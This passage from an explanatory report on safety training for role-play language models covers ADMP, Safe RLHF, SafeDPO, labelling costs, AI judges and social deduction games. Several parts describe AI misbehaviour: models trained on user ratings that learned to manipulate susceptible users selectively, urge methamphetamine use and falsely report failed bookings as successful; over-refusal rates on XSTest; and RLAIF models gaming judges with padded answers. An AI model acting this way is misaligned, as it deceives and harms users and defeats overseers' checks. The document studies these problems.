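The safety target is always the maximum, so raising the safety weight only lowers the role-play target. If the role-play reward model's raw scores ran from −5 to 5, the role-play target of 0.4 would correspond to a raw score of −1. Lowering this target builds in the assumption that a villain has to become less convincing in risky scenes.

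Given these targets, the model generates 20 replies to each of 4,886 prompts closely tied to the villains' stories. The researchers keep the replies whose safety score passes a threshold, add them to the original data and train again. This is rejection sampling followed by more SFT. The method uses supervised training on reward scores, without reinforcement learning or direct comparison of preference pairs, even though its name mentions preferences.

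### What the scores rewarded

Tang and colleagues compared ADMP with several other methods on two models. Higher numbers in the table are better. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model.

| Training method | LLaMA-3-8B role-play | LLaMA-3-8B safety | Mistral-Nemo role-play | Mistral-Nemo safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.614 | 0.475 | 0.684 | 0.597 |
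| SFT, then SimPO | 0.617 | 0.390 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| ADMP | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| ADMP with extra examples | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.722 |

On LLaMA-3-8B, the full method had both the best safety score and the best role-play score in this table, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two. On Mistral-Nemo, the extra examples raised safety from 0.680 to 0.722 but lowered role-play from 0.711 to 0.644, below the score for plain SFT. A developer couldn't predict which of these results a third model would produce.

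The safety averages cover only two of SafetyBench's seven categories, offensiveness and bias. On LLaMA-3-8B, the extra examples raised the bias score from 0.613 to 0.744, while the offensiveness score fell from 0.564 to 0.554. On Mistral-Nemo, almost all the gain was in offensiveness. Neither category measures whether a model gives instructions for a crime, so the comparison does not show whether ADMP would stop a model playing the Joker from explaining how to make a bomb.

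DPO's low safety scores probably reflect its training data rather than a failure of preference training itself. Tang and colleagues trained it on the reply rankings supplied with RoleBench. *RoleLLM* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes quality checks for whether a reply addressed the instruction, reflected the character's style and personality, and used the character's knowledge correctly. The RoleLLM team also removed refusals when cleaning the data. The pairs therefore probably rewarded good acting, and a refusal could rarely, if ever, have been the preferred reply.

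DPO raised the role-play score, as expected from pairs of that kind. A fair test of DPO as a safety method would need pairs in which labellers preferred the safer reply. The cleaning may also help explain why Zhao and colleagues' models refused so much less often after training on the same dataset.

Two other methods in the comparison, MODPO and RiC, did use the scores from the safety reward model. On LLaMA-3-8B their safety scores were only 0.457 and 0.476, worse than SFT, and their role-play scores fell slightly too. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning competing objectives. So adding a safety score to the training signal isn't enough, and how the method combines it with the role-play score also matters.

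The researchers also ran a small human evaluation. Three graduate students held 50 four-turn conversations with each of five trained versions, talking to villains such as the Joker, Voldemort and Norman Bates, then ranked one another's conversations without knowing which version had produced them. They rated the full ADMP method safest and about as good as the others at acting. They agreed reasonably well on safety, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but three raters and such short conversations provide only weak evidence.

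The published conversations show differences that the scores leave out. Asked about his favourite dish, the DPO version of Hannibal Lecter named human flesh, "legally obtained and humanely slaughtered". The ADMP version described a visually stunning dish that reflects the person eating it, a generic answer that any chef could give. Asked how he would kill a computer scientist, the ADMP Lecter mentioned disposing of the evidence and then proposed a lobster bisque in the victim's honour. The SFT version answered the same question by speaking only of winning the man's trust and disposing of him discreetly. That would not help a real murderer, though Tang and colleagues say both the SFT and DPO versions gave unsafe operational details.

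The safety targets the model wrote for the Joker also suggest that the second stage only partly worked. The model wrote −8.1 before his answer to a question about whether chaos ever bored him, and 3.0 before his answer about where he draws the line, in which he said he would not hurt children. Lecter's safety scores went as high as 30.6. The extra examples should have taught the model to write a high safety target when a user taunts a villain, yet all four scores it wrote for Anton Chigurh, the hitman from *No Country for Old Men*, were negative.

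### Safety as a limit

ADMP scores safety and role-play separately and tries to balance the two. A developer can instead set a limit on safety and ask for the best acting within it. The made-up scores below show the difference for three replies the Joker might give to a question about building a bomb. A cost above zero means the reply is harmful.

| Joker's reply | Role-play score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
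| Jokes his way through working instructions | 0.9 | 2 |
| Explains why he loves to watch a city panic | 0.8 | −1 |
| Drops the character and declines | 0.1 | −3 |

Suppose the developer multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the role-play score. With a weight of 0.02, the instructions have the highest total, 0.86. With a weight of 0.5, the flat refusal has the highest, 1.6. The speech about panic comes out on top at weights in between, such as 0.1. If the developer instead excludes every reply with a positive cost and picks the best acting from the rest, the speech is chosen and there is no weight to tune. The harder part is getting a cost model to score the speech as harmless.

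To train ordinary assistants, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which quality mattered more.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model in the usual way, and the harm comparisons train a cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher numbers. The safe and unsafe labels supply something that the Bradley-Terry formula lacks, a fixed zero. Each reply adds a further term to the cost model's loss:

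−log σ(s × cost), where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one

Suppose both replies in a pair contain a poison recipe, the first more harmful than the second, and the model gives them costs of −1 and −2. The comparison alone doesn't penalize these negative values, because it depends only on the difference between the costs. The extra term adds losses of about 1.31 and 2.13. If the model raises the costs to 2 and 1, the difference stays the same, but the extra losses fall to about 0.13 and 0.31, and both recipes now count as harmful.

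Dai and colleagues then use reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness within a limit on cost. With the KL penalty written out, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the objective is:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

subject to: average cost ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Training enforces it by subtracting λ × cost from the reward, raising λ while the replies' average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is within the limit. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a single weight in advance. Over three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, human evaluators found that the method improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

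However, the average cost can meet the limit even when some replies are harmful. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and a harmful tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. The developer can lower τ to −0.5, and this set would then fail, but a low average still doesn't rule out a rare and very harmful reply.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter rule that every reply must have a cost of zero or less, and gives harmful replies a reward of minus infinity. In the exact solution for preference training, the factor exp(reward/β) is then zero for a harmful reply, so the harmful share in the earlier example would end at 0% instead of 3.3%. Safe replies keep their relative probabilities, apart from the usual adjustment for reward.

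Nobody can put minus infinity into a training run, but Kim and colleagues show that they can get the same optimum by editing the preference pairs:

- If the preferred reply is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited pairs. If labellers had preferred the Joker's instructions to his speech about panic because the instructions were funnier, SafeDPO would reverse the pair. SafeDPO can also add a margin, Δ, that requires a wider gap between safe and unsafe replies. In the DPO example with a weighted gap of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, a margin of 2 would raise the loss to about 1.70, so training would push the model harder to widen the gap.

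Kim and colleagues trained and tested SafeDPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. A cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's replies as harmless, slightly below the theoretical 100%, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Human annotators gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, close to Safe RLHF's 0.932 and far above the 0.43 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SafeDPO scored 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.868 for SFT, partly because the SFT model often answered the unsafe questions.

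XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, shows a clearer drawback. It includes 250 harmless questions that can resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of them (31 questions), while Safe RLHF refused 3.2% (8). SafeDPO gave harmless replies to all of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, while Safe RLHF did so for 84.5%. DPO trained without the pairs in which labellers had preferred an unsafe reply gave harmless replies to 26.5%, so much of SafeDPO's improvement appears to come from the swapped pairs.

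Neither study tested role-play. A villain's ordinary dialogue is full of words that sound dangerous, so the over-refusal Kim and colleagues found could well be worse in role-play. The constraint also can't create good dialogue. If the only safe reply the starting model gives to a bomb question is a flat apology, SafeDPO will make that apology more likely. To get the speech about panic, the developer would need a starting model that sometimes produces it, preference pairs that reward it as good acting, and labellers who mark it as safe.

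### Villains who are too nice

Developers also hear the opposite complaint, that models are too well behaved to play a villain. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, suspected that safety training was responsible and built a benchmark to study the problem. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort fictional characters into four moral levels, then chose 200 from each. The table gives the average scores of the models they tested.

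| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Each model received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then listed the places where the performance departed from the character and rated each from 1 to 5 for severity. The score is:

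score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × number of turns

A character with two faults, rated 2 and 3, over five turns of dialogue scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 2.95. The 0.75 compensates for the extra chances to go wrong in a longer scene.

Scores drop most, by 0.43 points, between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only 0.09 lower than egoists. The difficulty therefore seems to begin with selfish characters, even those who don't want to hurt anyone. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Letting models reason before answering didn't help, and the villains' average fell slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57.

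The villains' traits with the highest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Cruelty was easier to play, at 3.33. Yi and colleagues give the example of two scheming fantasy rulers, Maeve and Erawan, who try to outwit each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6 kept it as a tense exchange of hints and provocations, and lost half as many points. GLM-4.6 also ranked first of the 18 model versions at playing villains, with a score of 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 ranked sixteenth in its standard version and fourteenth with reasoning switched on.

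Yi and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to be honest and helpful, which would make liars and egoists hard to play. This is plausible and fits the finding that models replace deceit with open aggression. But their study doesn't show that safety training is the cause, because they didn't compare any model with its version from before safety training or measure how strongly each model had been trained to be safe. They describe the Claude models as highly aligned, but two models they don't describe this way, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, played villains even worse.

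The paper's own results suggest another explanation. Villains who were also loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than for any of the vices above, and loyalty had a fairly high penalty even among moral paragons (3.43), although no safety training discourages it. Models may be bad at playing any character whose behaviour depends on a long history or a hidden motive, and deceitful characters have plenty of both. The language model doing the grading may also judge some traits more strictly than others.

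Researchers could settle this by taking one model before and after safety training, having both versions play the same villains, and asking human readers to judge the results without knowing which version wrote them. Tang and colleagues came closest, since they changed the training of a single model, but they varied the amount of villain dialogue and the method of scoring rather than safety training.

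A model can also play a villain badly and still give harmful answers. For example, a model whose Joker shouts when he should scheme may still give a bomb recipe when asked. Yi and colleagues measured whether a villain was true to character, but didn't check whether the replies contained usable help with a crime. Making villains blander therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a developer who wants both good acting and safe answers has to test for each.

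### Declining to play

A developer can also avoid the problem by having the model refuse to role-play with some users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a default version of ChatGPT for users the company knows or believes to be under 18. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that the model "should not role-play with a teen", according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*.

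OpenAI's guidelines for users under 18, as quoted in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), prohibit the model from enabling first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic or explicit. This would prevent a companion character from drawing a teenager into a violent fantasy, but read literally, it would also stop a 15-year-old from rehearsing a murder scene from *Macbeth* with the chatbot.

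Common Sense Media, a watchdog organisation for children's use of technology, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and published its results on 7 October. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but many of its other protections failed, and the organisation rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, the chatbot failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that warranted it. It also still spoke like a friend. KJZZ reports that when testers said their other friends thought they talked to it too much, it told them they didn't have to stop.

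OpenAI objected to how the researchers tested the product, especially its alerts to parents. Eric Porterfield, a spokesperson, said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's takes several hours to take effect and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still sent no alerts. The dispute affects the claim that alerts don't work, but it has little bearing on the role-play refusals, which don't depend on a linked parent.

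It's also unclear whether preference training caused the successful refusals. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, without a separate model. The model might decline because of its training or an instruction in the prompt, or a classifier might block the request before the user sees a reply. OpenAI refers to both "model protections" and "product interventions", but doesn't explain which stops role-play.

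Any such rule also depends on knowing the user's age. OpenAI uses a model that estimates age from signs such as when the user is active and what they talk about. Common Sense Media's testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged the claim.

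## What does preference data cost, and can AI judges or user ratings replace human labels?

Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both need labellers to judge the same replies once for quality and once for harm. For an ordinary assistant, labellers read a question and two answers. If the model is playing the Joker, they also have to know the character, follow a conversation of perhaps thirty turns, and work out whether he is threatening another character or the user.

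### What a role-play label involves

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, asked trained annotators to read a character's profile and a dialogue, then rank five possible replies. They picked the best and worst first, then ordered the rest by comparing them in pairs. About 35,000 dialogues gave roughly 205,000 preference pairs after filtering. The researchers combined these pairs with public data to train a reward model called RoleRM.

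Ranking saves reading time because an annotator can read a dialogue once, rank five replies and produce ten pairs for training. When the researchers trained only on pairs of replies ranked next to each other, such as second and third, training didn't converge reliably. Using all the pairs worked better, as did using only those that included the best or worst reply. Even experienced annotators found a full ranking hard, so in a final round several experts rechecked only the best and worst replies and threw out the cases they couldn't decide.

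Discarded pairs add to the cost. A separate test set began with 1,000 candidate pairs. A language model removed 287 with obvious faults, and three annotators with at least a master's degree rejected another 541, leaving 172. The annotators therefore reviewed about four pairs for each one they kept.

What a developer gets for the money also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Ding and colleagues told annotators to consider safety, but none of their eight conditions for a worst reply or five signs of a best one mentions harm. Two of the conditions for a worst reply are forgetting the persona and halting the conversation, which is what a flat refusal does. An annotator could follow these lists and rank the Joker's bomb recipe above his refusal. The six experts who labelled role-play dialogues for *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) had four criteria: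 consistency, interaction and story, language, and immersion. Harm was not among them, so a developer who wants replies judged for harm has to pay for that separately.

Labellers also have to read the worst replies. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Role-play is probably harder on labellers than single questions, because abuse or encouragement to self-harm can build up over a long, intimate conversation.

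### How often labellers agree

On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A simple model shows what that means for the labels. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

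agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 63% implies that each labeller is right with probability q of about 0.75, so roughly one label in four is wrong. A majority vote of three such labellers is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 85%, which is the argument for paying three people to label every pair. If agreement is 84%, q is about 0.91 and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

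The model fails where there is no right answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days. They chose the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If people can't reliably repeat their own slight preferences, hiring more of them won't reveal a right answer.

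Role-play raises questions of both taste and fact. Two labellers who disagree about whether a villain's speech is chilling may have different tastes. If they disagree about whether it gives a usable dose of a poison, one of them has made a mistake, and a vote or an expert can correct it. Ding and colleagues report disagreement on 14.2% of their raw role-play comparisons. Some of it arose because lines from books and scripts differed in style from lines written by a model, so they had a language model rephrase the human-written ones.

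### Two general datasets

Anthropic's 2022 data was an early large collection with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. It held about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm, with about four from a typical conversation. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. They chose workers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them for agreement. At one stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, and a reward model trained on such data learns the judgement of a small group.

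The dataset used to train SafeDPO was more tightly controlled. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) employed 28 full-time annotators and published 166,800 preference records. The annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They then compared two answers to the same question for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The dataset also includes single judgments based on both qualities.

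In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers explain how. The annotators marked both answers as unsafe and severely harmful but, in separate verdicts, chose the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful. With a single verdict, they would have had to prioritize either helpfulness or harmlessness.

Ji and colleagues also trained three models on each kind of label. With single verdicts as training data, evaluators preferred the trained version to the original on harmlessness in 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% of comparisons. With separate verdicts, the figures were 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5%. Helpfulness improved as well. The results favour paying for the second label, but they can't isolate its effect because the training method also differed. The researchers used ordinary RLHF with the single verdicts and Safe RLHF with the separate ones.

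GPT-4 wrote a suggested label and an explanation for each answer before the crowdworkers judged it. It then checked a fifth of every batch, and human inspectors and researchers sampled what passed. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 86.2% of the time. These rates overstate how often people would agree unaided, because the crowdworkers had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

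The dataset is less useful for fiction. Its annotation guide lists creative writing among the questions that can be too subjective to mark if neither text is clearly better. This rule makes sense for a general safety dataset, but it could exclude the comparisons a role-play developer needs, such as two frightening speeches of which only one is harmful.

### A budget for 10,000 pairs

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, give a price for human labels. Having three people label one pair cost 6.3 yuan, or 2.1 yuan per judgement. The data was general, so the price is only a starting point for role-play. The budget is:

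cost = pairs × labellers per pair × price per judgement

Having three people label each of 10,000 pairs costs 10,000 × 3 × ¥2.1 = ¥63,000, or about $8,750 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Getting a second verdict on each pair from three more people doubles the cost to ¥126,000.

The second verdict can cost much less if the same person gives both. Ji and colleagues estimated their annotators' pay at $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. Suppose a labeller earns $8.50 an hour, takes two minutes to read a dialogue with its two replies, and needs 30 seconds for each verdict. One verdict from each of three labellers on 10,000 pairs then takes 1,250 hours and costs $10,625. Two verdicts from each take 1,500 hours and cost $12,750, a fifth more. However, a labeller who has just praised a villain's wit may be more lenient about what he said.

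Reading time is therefore the main expense, and role-play dialogues are long. If reading each pair takes ten minutes, collecting one verdict per pair costs $44,625 and collecting two costs $46,750. These totals exclude writing the instructions, checking the work and replacing discarded pairs.

### Giving the rules to a model

*Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. In the first of the method's two stages, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then use SFT to train the model on the rewritten answers.

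The second stage is RLAIF. The AI judge answers a multiple-choice question about which of two answers, A or B, fits a written principle better, and the developers use its probability for each option as the label. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, the loss for the pair is:

loss = −0.7 × log σ(d) − 0.3 × log σ(−d)

Here d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.7, which happens when d is about 0.85. If an ordinary label named A as the winner, the loss on this pair would keep falling as d grew. The judge's uncertainty therefore limits how far one doubtful verdict can move the scores.

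The reward model still relied partly on human labels, learning from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Using AI for the harmlessness comparisons reduced labeling costs and spared people from reading harmful material.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). On a dialogue task about harmlessness, human raters judged 88% of replies harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% after SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

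The human figure comes from a rate of $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At that rate, a role-play label that requires reading 3,000 words would cost $6.60. The AI figure assumes GPT-4's 2023 price, which is now out of date, and two readings of about 830 tokens, with the replies in opposite orders. A year later, Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 to have the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo compare all 36 pairs among nine replies, which is less than ¥0.01 per pair. A developer can estimate the cost for any current model by multiplying the number of tokens by the price per token. For example, two readings of a 4,000-token dialogue at a hypothetical $2 per million tokens would cost 1.6 cents, plus a little for the judge's answer.

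### When AI labels reward style

Li and colleagues found a problem with AI labels that isn't reflected in the price. They started with a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, collected nine replies to each of 18,500 prompts and had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare them. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning with PPO, so this was RLAIF in the strict sense.

About 20 evaluators then compared the models' answers to 240 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

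| Model | Wins against the SFT model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (by definition) | 62.92% |
| Plain RLAIF | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| HRLAIF | 56.87% | 65.00% |

Plain RLAIF won more comparisons than it lost, but it gave fewer satisfactory answers than the SFT model (140 versus 151). It won mostly by making answers that were already good longer and better presented. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, for example, it added a long commentary that was partly wrong. The AI judge had rewarded detail and style without reliably detecting errors. It agreed with human checkers on 78% of open questions but on only 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is about what guessing would achieve.

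HRLAIF, short for hybrid RLAIF, splits the judge's task into smaller steps. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the judge first compares each reply's final answer with a known solution. Correct replies rank above wrong ones, and the judge then compares the reasoning in the correct ones. This raised the judge's accuracy to about 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The extra steps increased the price per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

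A villain's speech has no correct answer to check it against, so that half of the method doesn't carry over to role-play, though the other half might. Li and colleagues sent the SFT model 14,000 harmful prompts, removed the replies that contained stock refusals and had GPT-4 pick out the harmful ones among the rest, which left about 1,000 prompts. The model then rewrote each harmful reply as a harmless one, and the two versions became a preference pair. Human checkers judged GPT-4 to be about 88% accurate at spotting harm.

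A classifier marked 1.84% of the SFT model's replies to toxic prompts about minority groups as toxic. The lowest rate during training was 0.61% for plain RLAIF and 0.31% for HRLAIF. Evaluators were satisfied with 90% of the SFT model's answers to safety prompts, 95% of plain RLAIF's and 100% of HRLAIF's, but there were only 20 such prompts, so each five-point difference is a single answer.

A role-play developer could use the same procedure to rewrite the Joker's recipe as a speech about panic and keep both versions as a preference pair. The rewriting model would have to preserve the Joker's voice, or the pairs would only train the role-playing model to apologise.

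### How well AI judges read a character

Outside role-play, the case for AI judges looks strong. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and with AI annotators up to 90.33% of the time. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. It also lists biases towards long replies, replies from the judge's own model family, and replies in a particular position.

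Ding and colleagues tested judges on role-play itself. Each judge received a character's profile, the dialogue and two replies, and had to pick the reply that human annotators preferred. The judges answered twice, with the replies swapped the second time, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The researchers also had the judges score each reply separately, and reported whichever method worked better. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CharacterRM is an earlier reward model built for role-play.

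| Judge | All role-play pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.12 | 78.81 |
| GPT-5 | 67.55 | 60.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.24 | 61.02 |
| CharacterRM | 61.11 | 52.54 |
| RoleRM | 88.32 | 91.53 |

Although CharacterRM was built for role-play, its score on the safety pairs was close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 and Claude were not much better. In these pairs, the better reply had to avoid unsafe content and also stay in character, which may explain why judges with extensive safety training did so poorly. RoleRM led partly because its training labels followed criteria similar to the test's and came partly from the same collections of dialogue.

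The percentages imply a set of only 59 safety pairs, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 is about 11 pairs. The general-purpose judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer can't assume that a more capable model will judge safety in role-play better, because GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

AI judges can also misidentify who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two turns of dialogue from novels, scripts or educational videos and asked them to identify the second speaker from a short list of profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Training on role-play data didn't help and sometimes made models worse, while models trained to reason did better.

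The error rate on this test is higher than it would be in everyday use, because Zhou and colleagues used similar characters as the wrong answers and dropped every case in which another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident of the right one. The best judges also nearly always had the right speaker among their top two choices. But misidentifying the speaker matters for safety, because the meaning of "Nobody would miss you" depends on who says it to whom.

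Other evidence is more favourable to AI judges. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score role-play in murder mysteries. On 100 random samples per task, the average of the three scores produced much the same ranking as people's judgments. This is compatible with the weaker results above, because random samples contain many replies that are plainly good or bad, while preference training often depends on close pairs. The judges were also scoring how well models played their parts, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that they would catch a harmful reply.

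Adding AI judges helps less than adding people if the judges share a bias. In the simple model above, if three people are each independently wrong a quarter of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 15% of the time. If three AI judges all wrongly prefer the same long, confident replies, their majority vote is still wrong a quarter of the time. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were accurate or that they made the same mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes shared mistakes more serious because the policy learns to exploit them.

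### Users as unpaid labellers

A popular role-play app can also collect preferences from its users' behavior, which costs almost nothing. Users stop talking to characters that bore them and ask for a new reply when they dislike the first. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used such signals at Chai Research, a chatbot app company, and described the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

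They trained a reward model to predict from a reply whether the user would continue the conversation. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling that needs no reinforcement learning. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%.

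These numbers measure how much people used the app. A suicidal teenager might keep talking because a character is helping him find support, or because it is telling him that only the two of them understand each other. Both conversations would give the reward model the same positive label. A reply that led him to close the app and call a crisis line might even count as a failure.

Explicit ratings have a similar weakness, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations with users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-style chats, advice on risky choices, help with bookings and political questions. After each round, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations using KTO, a relative of DPO that needs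 only replies marked good or bad, not pairs.

The model learned to manipulate users who rewarded it for doing so. In one therapy-style chat, it told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. In the booking task, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulated them, while behaving properly with the rest.

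Such selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. A random check of 100 conversations would include two susceptible users on average, and none about 13% of the time. An average satisfaction score would not reveal the behaviour either, since the manipulated users are satisfied.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, and they used an AI judge to remove problematic conversations before training on the rest. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judge didn't catch. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward manipulative replies, but it does show that a small number of people who do could be enough to teach the model to manipulate.

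### Where to spend the money on people

AI judges remove most of the cost of reading, which grows with every pair and every page of dialogue. They don't remove the cost of deciding what the labels should mean or of finding out where the judge is wrong. On general data, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that AI labelling guided by human-verified examples matched trusted labels more often than either AI or human labelling alone. A developer could therefore have an AI judge label everything and pay people to check a tenth. At the prices from Li and colleagues, 10,000 pairs would cost:

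| Labelling method | One verdict | Two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Three people label every pair | ¥63,000 | ¥126,000 |
| An AI judge labels every pair | ¥89 | ¥178 |
| An AI judge labels every pair, and three people check 10% | ¥6,389 | ¥12,778 |

The mixed method costs about a tenth as much as using people throughout. But suppose the judge has approved usable instructions in 100 of the 10,000 pairs, perhaps because the villain delivered them as a joke. A random check of 1,000 pairs would find about ten of these and leave the other 90 in the training data. The ten are most useful for showing what the judge misses. The developer can rewrite the rubric to cover such jokes, run the judge on all 10,000 pairs again for another ¥89, and then have people check a fresh sample that includes more villains.

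## Why do wins and losses in social games teach so little about harmful speech?

The rules of a game decide who won, so no human labellers are needed. This is useful for training role-playing models, because their dialogues are long and expensive to have people read. Researchers usually choose social deduction games, in which players hold hidden roles and argue over who is lying. A player has to stay in role, read the other players and persuade them, much as a character in a story does.

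Werewolf is one of the most popular social games. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with seven players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose someone to kill each night. The other five are on the villagers' side and start out knowing only their own roles. Each night, the Seer can check a player's role and the Doctor can try to save someone. By day, the survivors talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they get rid of both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they equal the villagers in number. A werewolf who admits his role will probably be voted out, so he has to lie.

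Among Us is a similar game played on a map. In the version that Sarkar, Xia and colleagues built for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), four crewmates and one impostor walk around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates do tasks, and the impostor tries to kill them without witnesses. When someone reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, then all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor.

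### One result for many sentences

In Sarkar and colleagues' work, crewmates get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some reward for completing tasks, but no individual sentence is scored. This sparse reward makes it hard to work out which earlier action or sentence led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. A discussion among four survivors contains eight sentences and four votes, and a game can have more than one discussion. The result also depends on which players walked into which rooms.

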